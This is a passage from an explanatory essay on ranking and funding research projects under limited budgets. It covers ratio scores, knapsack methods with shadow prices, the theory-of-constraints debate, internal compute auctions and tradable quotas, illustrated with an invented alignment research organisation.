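Two other companies in their study, an American maker of medical products and a British nuclear firm, used a *productivity index*. They multiplied a project's expected commercial value by its chance of technical success, subtracted the remaining research spending, and divided the result by that spending. The subtraction lowers every ratio by 1, so projects rank in the same order as they would by value divided by spending.

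Cooper and Sommer use a simpler index, value divided by the dollars or person-days still needed, and track it over time. In their fictional Project Delta, the index starts at $16,700 per person-day. It should rise steadily because less work remains each month, but it falls in month seven after customers react coolly to early prototypes and some tasks take longer than planned. Even a flat index is a warning, since the index should rise for an ordinary project.

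Many companies rank projects without dividing their value by the resources they use. Cooper and colleagues found one company whose scoring model tended to rank large projects highest. They note that dividing each score by research spending would have moved some small, efficient projects up the list.

Cooper and Sommer's main example is a real company they call Clay Products. Its six projects needed a total of $2.6 million a quarter, but its budget was only $1.5 million, so most were moving slowly.

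| Project | Net present value ($ million) | Cost per quarter ($ million) | Index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Opaque Sheet | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11.4 | Fund |
| PE Filler-1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 9.6 | Fund |
| Mineral Replacement | 2.8 | 0.3 | 9.3 | Fund |
| Drilling Fluid | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 | Hold |
| Cosmetic Grade | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | Fund |
| Adsorbant-100 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Hold |

The company put Drilling Fluid on hold even though it had the largest net present value. The managers had combined the index with a scorecard, which moved Cosmetic Grade above Drilling Fluid. The greedy rule selects the same projects without the scorecard, because the first three use $1.3 million and the remaining $0.2 million is enough for Cosmetic Grade but not for Drilling Fluid.

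The four funded projects are worth $14.1 million, and no other set within the budget is worth more. Funding Drilling Fluid leaves only $0.5 million for other projects, and the best total is then $11.5 million. If the managers leave it out, the other five projects together cost $1.6 million, which is still over budget, so they also have to drop Adsorbant-100, which is worth the least. If projects could be partly funded, the highest possible total would be about $14.5 million, so the managers could have known they were within 3% of the best without checking every combination.

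This check measures each project's size by its quarterly cost, as the managers did, but Cooper and Sommer's formula divides by the cost of finishing the project. The two methods give the same order only if the projects have about the same time left to run. Suppose Super-Opaque Sheet had eight quarters to go and Drilling Fluid only two. They would then need $4 million and $2 million to finish, and their ratios would be about 1.4 and 2.9. Drilling Fluid would move ahead of the project at the top of the list. The published figures do not include remaining durations, so they do not show whether the company was right to put Drilling Fluid on hold.

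### What the wrong formula loses

Pannell and Gibson (2014), in *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, estimated how much an environmental programme loses by ranking projects badly. They started with 129 real projects, nearly all Australian, whose costs and benefits other analysts had already estimated. They used these estimates to work out how widely the projects varied in the value of the environmental asset, the chance of failure, the cost and other quantities.

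They then had a computer generate 100 imaginary projects with the same kind of variation. It ranked them by benefit divided by cost and funded them in order until the money ran out, giving the last project whatever was left. Next it ranked the same projects by a faulty formula and added up the true benefits of those it funded. Pannell and Gibson repeated this 1,000 times for each formula and budget. The table shows the average share of the benefits lost.

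| Budget as a share of the cost of all projects | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out costs | 35% | 31% | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| Adding factors instead of multiplying | 23% | 14% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Both mistakes | 42% | 37% | 30% | 21% | 12% |
| Choosing at random | 89% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 55% |

Ranking mistakes do the most damage when money is tight. A programme that can fund only a few projects needs to choose the outstanding ones, and a faulty formula can easily rank them too low. With enough money for nearly every project, the programme would fund most of the good ones however it ranked them.

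The loss from leaving a quantity out of the ranking depends on how much that quantity varies relative to its average. Leaving out costs causes a large loss because project costs varied widely, with an average of $6.7 million and a standard deviation of $7.8 million. But leaving out the expected level of adoption lost at most 2%, because adoption was high for most projects. When Pannell and Gibson lowered average adoption from 0.8 to 0.2 and kept the spread the same, the loss at the smallest budget rose to 20%.

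Results from a single set of projects can be misleading. One formula added the factors and left out the costs and the effectiveness of the proposed work. With a 10% budget, it lost 36% on average, but the loss ranged from 15% to 69% in 95% of the simulated rounds. An organisation that compares two formulas on one quarter's proposals may therefore see the worse one do better, as ranking by value alone does with the six invented projects.

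The averages also depend on the assumed projects. In an earlier simulation that Pannell describes in *Ranking environmental projects 2*, leaving out costs lost 19% at a 10% budget, compared with 26% in the later one. Subtracting costs from benefits lost 12%.

The losses from ignoring costs could be larger or smaller in research than in conservation, depending partly on how much projects differ in their use of the scarce resource. Grants in the UK's Alignment Project differed by a factor of twenty, which suggests that ignoring costs there would lose a lot of value. But if every proposal in a queue needed between 20 and 30 reviewer hours, dividing by those hours would change the ranking little.

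Costs and benefits were also unrelated in the environmental data, but in research a larger training run may well produce a more valuable result. If value rose in exact proportion to GPU-hours, every project would have the same ratio score, and leaving GPU-hours out of the ranking would lose nothing. Real proposals probably fall between these two extremes.

Being able to part-fund the last project matters when a budget covers only a few projects. The smallest budget in the simulation averaged about $17 million, enough for two or three projects of average cost. A research organisation that could afford so few would often be unable to split the last one. It would then face the same difficulty as the organisation that could not fit A, and the simulation does not include the resulting loss.

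The largest difference is in the quality of the estimates. When Pannell and Gibson also added random errors of 30% to each benefit factor, the correct formula lost 13% of the benefits at the smallest budget and 1% at the largest. They conclude that environmental programmes should fix their formulas before paying for better information. Research organisations should fix their formulas too, since it costs almost nothing. But estimates of what research is worth can be several times too high or too low, and the simulation included no errors in the costs. It therefore gives little reason to think that better estimates would be a poor investment for research organisations.

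An organisation can run the same test on its own records, using the value scores and resource estimates from a few past rounds. It can draw many random sets of proposals and rank each set twice, once by value alone and once by value per unit of the resource. It can then compare the total value funded under each ranking at the budget it expects to have, funding only whole projects.

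## Choosing projects when two resources are limited

Suppose some of the invented organisation's senior researchers leave, and its reviewer hours for the quarter fall from 150 to 65. It still has 84 thousand GPU-hours. The six proposals together need 147 reviewer hours and 128 thousand GPU-hours, so the organisation is now short of both.

Ranking by value per GPU-hour puts C, the theory paper, first. C needs only one thousand GPU-hours but takes 60 of the 65 reviewer hours. F uses four of the remaining five, and the organisation ends the quarter with 50 units of value and 73 thousand unused GPU-hours.

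Ranking by value per reviewer hour starts with D and F. They leave too few GPU-hours for A, so the organisation adds E and gets 108 units. That is better, but 38 reviewer hours and 22 thousand GPU-hours go unused. The best set is A, B and F, which is worth 150 units. Neither ranking produces this set because each accounts for only one of the two scarce resources.

### Two limits and two prices

This is the same knapsack problem with a second limit. Besides its *g*ᵢ thousand GPU-hours, project *i* now needs *h*ᵢ reviewer hours, of which the organisation has *H*. The funded set must still fit the GPU budget, and it must also satisfy

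*h*₁*x*₁ + *h*₂*x*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *H*,

where *x*ᵢ is again 1 for a funded project and 0 for any other.

The *linear relaxation* of this problem lets each *x*ᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, so projects can be partly funded. An ordinary spreadsheet solver can solve it. The best divisible solution splits at most one project when there is one limit and at most two when there are two. Here it funds E and F in full, 98% of A and 58% of B. This uses up both resources and yields about 168 units, so no set of whole projects can be worth more than that.

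The relaxation also gives a shadow price for each resource. With one more reviewer hour, the organisation could expand B by about 2.6% of its full size, taking the extra GPU time from A, which would shrink by about 0.2%. B would gain 1.04 units and A would lose 0.20, so the extra hour is worth about 0.85 units. A similar exchange gives a shadow price of about 1.22 units per thousand GPU-hours.

There is a quicker way to find both prices. If a partly funded project were worth more than the resources it uses, the organisation would gain by expanding it, and if it were worth less, by shrinking it. At the best solution, the charge for each split project must therefore equal its value. Writing *y* for the price of a thousand GPU-hours and *z* for the price of a reviewer hour, A and B give two equations:

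60*y* + 20*z* = 90

5*y* + 40*z* = 40

The solution is *y* ≈ 1.22 and *z* ≈ 0.85. The *combined score* of a project is its value divided by the priced sum of both uses:

Combined score = *v*ᵢ ÷ (*y**g*ᵢ + *z**h*ᵢ)

A project with a score of 1 is worth exactly what its resources could produce elsewhere.

| Project | Value score | Charge for GPU-hours | Charge for reviewer hours | Combined score | Share funded if divisible |
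|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F. Replications | 20 | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.28 | 100% |
| E. Test dataset | 36 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 1.21 | 100% |
| A. Large training study | 90 | 73.0 | 17.0 | 1.00 | 98% |
| B. Interpretability study | 40 | 6.1 | 33.9 | 1.00 | 58% |
| D. Automated sweep | 52 | 48.7 | 4.2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| C. Theory paper | 30 | 1.2 | 50.9 | 0.58 | 0% |

The greedy rule now funds F and E, after which A and B tie. A has the larger share in the relaxation, so the rule funds it first, and the total is 146. Funding B first would leave no room for A, and the total would be only 96.

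The best set includes B instead of E and is worth 4 units more. If B's value score is 4 units too high, the two sets are tied, so reviewers with time for another look should use it to compare B with E.

They can rule out C, although it came first in the GPU ranking. Each project's value is its charge plus a remainder, which can be negative. The charges for any set that fits both budgets total at most 157.4 units, the charge for both budgets in full. Only E and F are worth more than their charges, by 10.6 units together, which gives the upper limit of 167.9. C is worth 22.1 less than its charge, so a set that includes C can be worth at most 145.8, which is less than the greedy set's 146.

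A simpler method, which needs no solver, divides each project's value by the sum of the shares of the two budgets it would use. Project A, for example, would use 71% of the GPU-hours and 31% of the reviewer hours. This method assumes that the two whole budgets are equally valuable, but at the shadow prices the GPU budget is worth 102 units and the reviewer budget 55. The method ranks D ahead of A and selects D, E and F, which are worth 108 in total.

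Shadow prices are less reliable as a guide to buying more of both resources. Three thousand more GPU-hours would add nothing, because no better set would fit. Seventeen more reviewer hours would add 16 units, by making room for A, B and E. Buying both would make room for A, B, E and F, worth 186 units, a gain of 36. At the shadow prices, the same purchase would appear to add only 18. An organisation that considers hiring reviewers and renting processors separately could easily miss the gain from doing both.

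Finding the exact set is still easy. The table from the single-limit method needs an entry for each pair of budgets instead of one for each budget. For 300 proposals, 84 thousand GPU-hours and 65 reviewer hours, that makes about 1.7 million entries, which a laptop can compute in seconds.

### The dispute over the theory of constraints

Factories face the same choice when several products compete for the same machines. Under Eliyahu Goldratt's *theory of constraints*, a method of managing production, managers find the bottleneck and rank products by what they earn per minute there. A product's earnings are its sales price minus the cost of its materials.

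Martin's *TOC Problem 1* gives an example derived from one of Goldratt's. Product Y earns $235 and takes 15 minutes in the bottleneck department, while product Z earns $300 and takes 30 minutes. Y earns $15.67 per minute of bottleneck time and Z earns $10. The factory earns $32,500 a week if it fills its orders for Y first, but $29,100 if it starts with Z because each unit earns more. Running the factory costs $30,000 a week, so the order of production decides whether it makes a profit.

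With a single bottleneck, Goldratt's method is the same as the ratio score. The dispute was about several bottlenecks. In 1992 Luebbe and Finch compared Goldratt's method with linear programming, the general technique for solving problems like the relaxation above. Hsu and Chung (1998), in *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems*, report that Luebbe and Finch preferred Goldratt's method because it gives managers every product's earnings per bottleneck minute, while linear programming gives prices only for the few limits that bind. But those prices are enough to score every product, as the combined score does for the six projects.

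Luebbe and Finch also concluded that linear programming gave no better results. According to Warren's *Production Mix Problems*, they based this on a single example that Goldratt published. In 1993 Plenert produced two examples with several bottlenecks in which Goldratt's method did not find the best mix.

Hsu and Chung adapted one of them. A factory makes four products on seven machines, each with 2,400 minutes available, and five of the machines are too slow to meet demand. Ranking products by earnings per minute on the most overloaded machine gives a plan that fits that machine exactly but overloads two others by 500 and 550 minutes, so the factory cannot carry it out. If the factory follows the same ranking but makes only as much as every machine allows, it earns $11,100. Linear programming finds a mix that earns $11,873.

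Maday and Posnack defended Goldratt's method by disputing a counterexample by Lee and Plenert, while Fredendall and Lea defended it by proposing a search for improvements close to the greedy answer. Others have argued that the method should aim for a good plan in a factory where conditions keep changing, and that judging it against the best possible plan is unfair.

Hsu and Chung offered the most complete repair of Goldratt's method. Their version deals with the worst bottleneck first, then finds the machine that is now most overloaded. It recalculates the ratio of what each product earns to how much of that machine it uses, allowing for the changes needed to keep the first bottleneck exactly full, and cuts back the product with the lowest ratio. It repeats this until no machine is overloaded. In their test, every step gave the same result as the dual simplex method, a standard way to do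 linear programming. The repair works, but it lacks the simple ranking that made the original attractive.

Warren uses a small example based on Lee and Plenert's work to show that choosing a different bottleneck does not help. One product earns 2 and takes 3 hours on the first machine and 1 on the second. Another earns 1 and takes 1 hour on the first and 2 on the second. The machines have 75 and 100 hours available. Ranking the products by earnings per hour on either machine yields 50, while making 10 of the first product and 45 of the second yields 65. At the shadow prices of 0.6 and 0.2 an hour, both products have a combined score of 1. Because the scores tie, the factory cannot use them to decide how much of each product to make and has to take the quantities from the relaxation.

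Warren then proves that the loss has no upper limit. The example has *n* products and *n* machines, each with 100 hours available. Every product earns 1 per unit and needs one hour on its own machine and 1/(*n* − 1) hours on each of the others. The greedy rule picks one product and makes 100 units of it, earning 100. Production then stops, because that product's own machine is full and every other product needs it too. Making 50 units of every product would also fit within the available hours and earn 50*n*. With 20 products, the greedy rule earns a tenth of the possible earnings.

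This proof uses as many limits as products, but two limits can cause as large a loss if projects differ enough. For example, a project worth 1 unit might need one GPU-hour and all 65 reviewer hours. It would score 1,000 units per thousand GPU-hours, so it would come first in a ranking by GPU-hours and leave no reviewer hours for any other project that needs them. The relaxation helps limit the loss. The best set is worth no more than the projects the relaxation funds in full plus the one or two it splits. The most valuable of three options, the fully funded projects together or either split project alone, is therefore worth at least a third of the best set. In the six-project example, E and F together are worth 56 units, A alone is worth 90, and B alone is worth 40. A is the best of these options, but ranking by combined score does much better, with 146.

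The critics have the stronger mathematical argument. *Optimal product mix decisions based on the Theory of Constraints* (2005) concludes that when several products share more than one binding limit, Goldratt's method finds the best mix only in special cases. Linhares (2009), in *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision*, shows that even with one bottleneck, the best mix of whole units can include the product with the lowest value per unit of the bottleneck resource.

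Iowa State University's teaching material *Optimum Product Mix* recommends ranking products when one resource is limited and using linear programming when several are. In its example, a factory moves a technician from inspection to finishing, and both departments become bottlenecks. Ranking by finishing time would then earn $330,000 a week, ranking by inspection time would earn $315,000, and the best mix would earn $360,000.

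Losses of 8% to 13% are smaller than the likely errors in research value scores. An organisation might therefore accept the defenders' argument that a good plan is enough, but only if it knows its own loss is that small. The loss could be much larger, as with the six projects, where the GPU ranking loses two thirds of the attainable value. Solving the relaxation takes minutes and shows how much value the organisation could be losing.

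### Central decisions and posted prices

The simplest way to apply the method is for one office to collect every team's estimates, solve the problem and announce the result. Getting accurate estimates is harder than the arithmetic. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel point out in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management* that managers of a large research project need information that only the teams have, and that teams have reasons to misstate it.

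Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, describe how teams on space missions ask for more than they need because they expect a cut. Teams that are still unhappy appeal to the manager or the manager's manager, since an appeal takes little more than the time to prepare some slides. The manager often then tries to satisfy everybody or cuts everybody equally.

Central decisions also influence what people propose. Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that access to processors at Google now goes mostly to high-priority work such as improving Gemini, its main AI model. Andrew Dai, who left to found a company, told Bloomberg that researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions that might help the next version of Gemini. He also said that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about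 three months to make room for a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work. An alignment organisation could lose unusual proposals in the same way if teams learn what kinds of results its scorers prefer.

The office could post the two prices and let each team decide whether its project is worth the charge. At prices of 1.22 and 0.85, E and F would go ahead, C and D would withdraw, and A and B would break even. If A and B both went ahead alongside E and F, the four projects would need 87 thousand GPU-hours and 82 reviewer hours, more than the organisation has of either.

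Prices of 1.20 and 0.86 solve the problem. They put A's charge at 89.2, just under its value, and B's at 40.4, just over its value. The teams would choose A, E and F on their own. No pair of prices would lead them to the best set, because any prices at which they would choose both A and B would also lead them to choose E, and the three together need 78 reviewer hours.

The margins are very thin, though. If A's team valued its study at 89 instead of 90, it would withdraw, and the total would fall from 146 to 56. Posted prices work better when every project is small compared with the budget, because one team's mistake then has little effect on the total. Teams must also pay with something they would rather keep, since otherwise they have no reason to withdraw.

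### Auctions and tokens

An auction can set the prices without a central list of value scores. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at Google in which engineering teams received budgets of internal dollars and could buy and sell processors, memory and disk space in different computing clusters.

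Each team listed the bundles of resources that would suit it equally well and the most it would pay for any one of them. A program started with low prices and added up what the teams wanted. It raised the price of anything in short supply and repeated this until demand no longer exceeded supply. A team received a whole bundle or nothing, and every winner paid the same unit price for the same resource. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes.

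Google ran six of these auctions over several months. Starting prices were higher in crowded clusters, and most winning bids were for resources in emptier ones. But some teams paid a large premium to stay where they were, because moving their software would have taken a lot of engineering work. A central planner would have had trouble identifying those teams. Bidders also learned quickly. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1%.

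Google's auctions are good evidence that an organisation can price several resources at once, but weaker evidence that doing so leads to better projects. Stokely and colleagues report that Google used its machines more fully, but they acknowledge that the auction balances supply and demand without maximising anything. They also saw teams start to profit from price differences between auctions. The auctions covered only machines, so they don't show how to price a senior researcher's time.

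At Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, researchers received credits to buy time on chips at prices that moved with demand, Dai and another former researcher, Anna Goldie, told Bloomberg. Goldie said that some pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Pooling lets several people back a project that none of them has enough credits to run alone. But no such pool could cover a training run that needs much of the company's capacity, so somebody has to decide centrally whether to make room for it.

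Bidding can fail even when people are used to markets. At Jane Street, a trading firm, staff bid in dollars per processor-hour for time on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The winners pay a price set by the next-highest bids. An engineer who works on the cluster said on the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads, that a bid cannot show how urgent a job is. One job may be worth $10,000 whether it runs today or tomorrow, while another is worth $5,000 now and nothing in an hour. People overpay for large jobs that could have waited until night, and some write programs to predict when the cluster will be cheap. A research auction would need to let teams state a deadline as well as a price.

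Most research organisations would use tokens instead of dollars, and tokens have value only if teams can run out of them. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes two systems, Bellagio and Mirage, that auctioned shared research equipment for virtual currency. AuYoung and colleagues warn that if currency is easy to get, users will always bid as much as they can. Both systems shared the proceeds of each auction among all users, so a user who held back at busy times could save for a later burst of work. A tax on large savings kept users from saving indefinitely.

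Both systems chose winners with a greedy rule that ranked bids by value divided by the size and length of the request. They ran the rule ten times with different orderings of the top bids and kept the best result. The same method would help with the six invented projects, because moving E behind A and B in the list of combined scores gives F, A and B, the best set.

Somebody still has to decide how many tokens each team gets. Wessen and Porter suggest equal shares, or shares based on past budgets or past use of the resource. They argue that it is better to settle this once at the start than to resolve every later conflict separately. In research, though, dividing the tokens is a large part of choosing the projects. A team with a brilliant proposal and few tokens will lose to a team with a mediocre proposal and many. Basing shares on past use also favours teams that were already well supplied.

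### Quotas that teams can trade

Separate quotas are even simpler. The organisation gives each programme a fixed number of GPU-hours and reviewer hours, and the programme chooses its own projects. Nobody has to compare value scores across programmes, but resources can go to programmes where they do little good.

Suppose the invented organisation has two programmes. The first proposed A, C and D, and the second proposed B, E and F. Each gets half of both resources, which is 42 thousand GPU-hours and 32.5 reviewer hours. Neither has enough for its largest projects, so the first funds D and the second funds E and F, for a total value of 108. If the second programme gives the first 18 thousand GPU-hours in exchange for 12 reviewer hours, the first can replace D with A, gaining 38 units, and the second can replace E with B, gaining 4. Together they then fund the best set, worth 150.

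NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn used trades of this kind. Matson (2010) explains in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* that managers usually keep a reserve of money, mass, electrical power and data capacity, and hand it out when an instrument team gets into trouble. Teams then hide any surplus in case the managers take it back. On Cassini, managers divided the whole reserve of about 15% among the teams at the start and let them trade it. A broker and software helped arrange swaps among three or four parties, and senior managers could veto any trade.

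All 18 instruments flew. For the 12 teams whose results Wessen and Porter report, costs stayed within 1% of the first estimates, and the total mass of the instruments fell by 7%. These accounts may be biased, since Matson was the mission's project scientist and Wessen and Porter promote such markets. There was also no version of the mission without trading to compare against. The teams knew that any instrument delivered on time and within its limits would fly, so the market never had to choose among projects. It is therefore a better model for adjusting allocations after an organisation has chosen its projects than for choosing them.

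Trading works best when a unit is worth the same whoever supplies it. That is true of a kilogram, a watt or an hour on a given type of GPU, but may not be true of a reviewer hour. B needs a reviewer who understands interpretability, so twelve hours from a specialist in training methods would do little for it. Matson warns that uncertainty about what people are trading "kills" the system, so a trade in reviewer hours should name the reviewer. If only one person can review B, that person's hours are a third limited resource and should have their own constraint and price in the relaxation.

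## Allowing for overlap, dependence and large bets

Adding up value scores gives the right total only if each project is worth the same whatever else the organisation funds. This is often untrue of research projects, because two teams may be trying to solve the same problem, or one may need a tool that another has yet to build.

### Overlapping projects

Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of finding a fix for the same flaw, and the fix is worth 100 units. Each project is worth 50 units alone. Finding the fix twice is worth no more than finding it once, so the value of the pair depends on the chance that at least one succeeds. If that chance is 60%, the projects are worth 60 units together, and the second adds only 10 to the first.

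The ratio score should use a project's *marginal value*, which is the value it adds to the projects already chosen. Suppose two projects each need 10 reviewer hours. If the first adds 50 units of value and the second then adds 10 more, their ratio scores are 5 and 1.

A 60% chance of at least one success means the two projects usually succeed or fail together, perhaps because both rely on the same assumption. If their outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, and the second project would add 25 units. A second attempt at a problem is therefore worth more if it could work for reasons unrelated to the first.

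Overlap between proposals can change which set is best. In the invented example with 84 thousand GPU-hours and enough reviewers, the best set was A, B, C and E, worth 196 units. Suppose the large training study (A) would produce much of the data that the test dataset (E) is meant to supply, so that the two are worth 100 units together instead of 126. That set is then worth 170, and the best set becomes A, B, C and the replications (F), worth 180.

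Each team can name the proposals that would make its own less useful. Reviewers can then score just those together, instead of examining every pair of proposals for overlap.

Astronomers who allocate time on the Hubble Space Telescope make a similar check. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which manages the telescope's science programme, uses panels of astronomers to assess requests. According to STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures*, outside experts grade many of the smallest requests, and the panel chairs see the likely winners before they meet so that they can spot duplicates. Brotherton (2008), who sat on one of the panels, wrote that panels sometimes want to support only one of two competing proposals.

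### Choosing by marginal value

The greedy rule needs one change to allow for overlap. Each time the organisation funds a project, it recalculates how much every remaining project would add, then funds the one that adds the most per unit of the binding resource.

This rule has a guarantee if adding a project never lowers the total value and projects show *diminishing returns*, which means that a project never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. Let *G* be the budget, *V*\* the value of the best set and *V* the value of the projects chosen so far.

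1. Adding the whole best set to the chosen projects would raise the total by at least *V*\* − *V*.
2. Under diminishing returns, the separate marginal values of the projects in the best set must add up to at least that much.
3. Those projects need at most *G* between them, so at least one of them adds (*V*\* − *V*) ÷ *G* or more per unit of the resource.
4. The rule takes a project at least as good as that one. A project that uses a tenth of the budget therefore closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap.

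If every project is small, the gap when the budget runs out is at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of *V*\*, so the organisation gets at least 63% of the best possible value.

Large projects weaken the guarantee, because the next project on the list may need more of the scarce resource than remains. If the organisation could fund that project as well, it would be sure of at least 63% of the best possible value. The more valuable of the greedy set and the best single project is therefore worth at least half of that, or about 32%. These percentages are worst cases, and when A and E overlap, the rule funds B, C, D, E and F, which are worth 178 of a possible 180.

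Diminishing returns also apply to whole research programmes, which an organisation can usually make larger or smaller. Loch and Kavadias (2002), in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection of NPD Programs Using Marginal Returns*, make this point about companies that develop new products. Choosing the best combination of fixed projects is hard, but these companies can adjust their spending on each product line, so they can divide a scarce budget by comparing how much value a little more money would add to each.

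In another invented example, an organisation has 80 reviewer hours to divide between interpretability and oversight (research on how people can supervise AI systems). The table shows the expected value each extra block of hours would add.

| Reviewer hours | Interpretability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Second 20 | 36 | 24 |
| Third 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Fourth 20 | 6 | 4 |

Interpretability is worth 50% more than oversight at every size. If the organisation ranked the two programmes as wholes, it would give all 80 hours to interpretability and get 120 units. If it instead took the most valuable block each time, it would give 40 hours to each programme and get 160 units.

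### Hedging between views of alignment

In this example, splitting the hours evenly gives the highest expected value, so the organisation doesn't have to be cautious to choose it. Suppose researchers disagree about whether interpretability or oversight will solve alignment, and the organisation thinks the chances are 60% and 40%. Work on the wrong approach is worth nothing. On the right approach, the first 20-hour block is worth 100 units and the next three are worth 60, 30 and 10. The table above shows these values multiplied by the two chances. Splitting the hours is best because the early hours on either programme achieve much more than the later ones.

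Now suppose that returns don't diminish, and every 20 hours on the right approach is worth 100 units. Spending all 80 hours on interpretability has an expected value of 240 units but a 40% chance of achieving nothing. An even split is worth 200 units whichever view is right. The split lowers the expected value by a sixth, so an organisation would choose it only if it were averse to risk.

Humanity may need to avoid betting everything on one solution, which is one argument for hedging. But if a second working solution would add little to the first, the value scores should already show diminishing returns, and an organisation that also subtracts something for risk counts the same concern twice. It can also include danger to itself in the scores, for example by estimating what would be lost if two years without results ended its funding.

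The field can also be diverse without every organisation working on everything. Suppose other groups have already done the equivalent of the first 40 hours on interpretability. The next two blocks are worth only 18 and 6 units, so the organisation should give 60 of its 80 hours to oversight, even though it thinks oversight is less likely to be the right approach.

Some people will still want to hedge after taking all this into account. The organisation can then work out the best allocation with and without the hedge to show them how much they would give up. In the example without diminishing returns, this is 40 units.

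### Prerequisites and shared tools

The guarantee for the marginal greedy rule no longer holds when some projects raise the value of others. Suppose a simulated workplace for testing AI agents takes 20 reviewer hours to build and is worth only 5 units by itself. Two studies that need it would take 20 reviewer hours each and be worth 60 and 40 units.

| Item | Value score | Reviewer hours | Ratio score |
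|---|---|---|---|
| Environment alone | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Environment and first study | 65 | 40 | 1.63 |
| Environment and both studies | 105 | 60 | 1.75 |

If the last project to get hours has a ratio score of 1.5, the greedy rule rejects the environment when it is scored alone, and neither study can go ahead without it. Scoring the environment together with the studies puts all three above the cutoff. The organisation can list each sensible combination as a single item and choose at most one. An exact solver needs only the extra condition that it can't choose a study without the environment.

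If the organisation adds the studies' 100 units to the environment's score, it must not also score the studies separately, or it will count their value twice. It should also allow for the chance that the environment fails. If the environment has a 70% chance of working, and the organisation would drop the studies if it failed, the expected value is 73.5 units and the expected use is 48 hours, so the ratio score falls to 1.53, barely above the cutoff.

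A shared tool may produce no research result but save hours that other projects would use. Suppose a program that checks experiment logs needs 30 reviewer hours to design and test, and would save four reviewer hours on each of 15 funded projects this quarter. The 60 hours saved are worth about 1.5 units each, so the tool has a value score of 90 and a ratio score of 3. If it saved GPU-hours instead, and the organisation had GPUs to spare, the savings would be worth nothing.

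Researchers might not propose shared tools even when they are allowed to. STScI's *HST Proposal Categories* invites astronomers to propose work on calibrating Hubble's instruments, as long as it helps the whole community and not just one project. STScI offers the same kind of funding for this work as for ordinary observations. But Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, counts no calibration proposals among the 884 proposals in the latest annual round. STScI already calibrates the most popular instrument settings itself, so there may be little need for more. Astronomers may also prefer to work on their own discoveries. An organisation that needs a shared tool may have to commission it.

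### Does the ratio favour small, safe projects?

Dividing by hours does not in itself penalise risk or size. A project that needs ten times as many hours as another and yields ten times as much value has the same ratio. But large or unusual projects can still rank too low if estimators undervalue them.

Hubble's records show how hard it can be to tell whether that is happening. Astronomers count Hubble's observing time in orbits around the Earth. Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, counted the papers that used data from each observing programme and the citations to those papers, then divided both counts by the programme's number of orbits. The table gives the median for each type of programme, with STScI's current size limits.

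| Type of programme | Papers per orbit | Citations per orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Very Small (1–15 orbits) | 0.67 | 21.5 |
| Small (16–34) | 0.28 | 11.3 |
| Medium (35–74) | 0.17 | 7.7 |
| Large (75 or more) | 0.13 | 7.1 |
| Treasury (usually large) | 0.44 | 28.3 |

An orbit spent on a typical Very Small programme led to about three times as many citations as one spent on a typical Large programme. These figures probably exaggerate the case for small projects. A paper that uses data from many programmes counts once for each of them, and Shaw and colleagues mention one that used 1,652. Each extra paper raises citations per orbit most for programmes with few orbits. The figures also cover only programmes that won time, whereas any orbits STScI moved away from Large programmes would go to small proposals that it now rejects.

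Treasury programmes suggest that size is not the main problem. They usually get large amounts of time too, but they are meant to produce data that many astronomers can use for different purposes. Their median number of citations per orbit is four times that of ordinary Large programmes. One of them, the CANDELS galaxy survey, accounts for roughly 8% of all citations to Hubble research. Part of the Treasury programmes' lead is due to hindsight, because Shaw and colleagues moved a few celebrated early surveys into that category.

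On the newer James Webb Space Telescope, Large programmes produce 5.4 citations per hour, compared with 3.0 for Very Small ones. These are early figures from only 17 Large programmes. Shaw and colleagues also warn that papers and citations are not the same as scientific results.

The objection is therefore right when most of a project's value comes from later use by other people but estimators count only what the team itself will publish. A large open dataset for testing alignment methods could easily be undervalued in this way. The objection is also right when reviewers give unfamiliar methods too low a chance of success, which an organisation can check by comparing its past forecasts for such methods with the results. Without either mistake, a low ratio score means the same hours would do more good elsewhere, and the organisation should fund the smaller projects.

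### The dispute over Jerry Tworek's requests

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after seven years. He had run its reasoning-models team and belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article, reports that Tworek hoped to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it has already learned. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed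 with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the company's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

If Pachocki judged the chances correctly, refusing was the right decision under any ranking by expected value. If he underrated an unfamiliar approach, he made the kind of mistake that critics of ratio scores worry about. The article relies on unnamed sources here and does not say how much Tworek asked for or what he expected to achieve with it.

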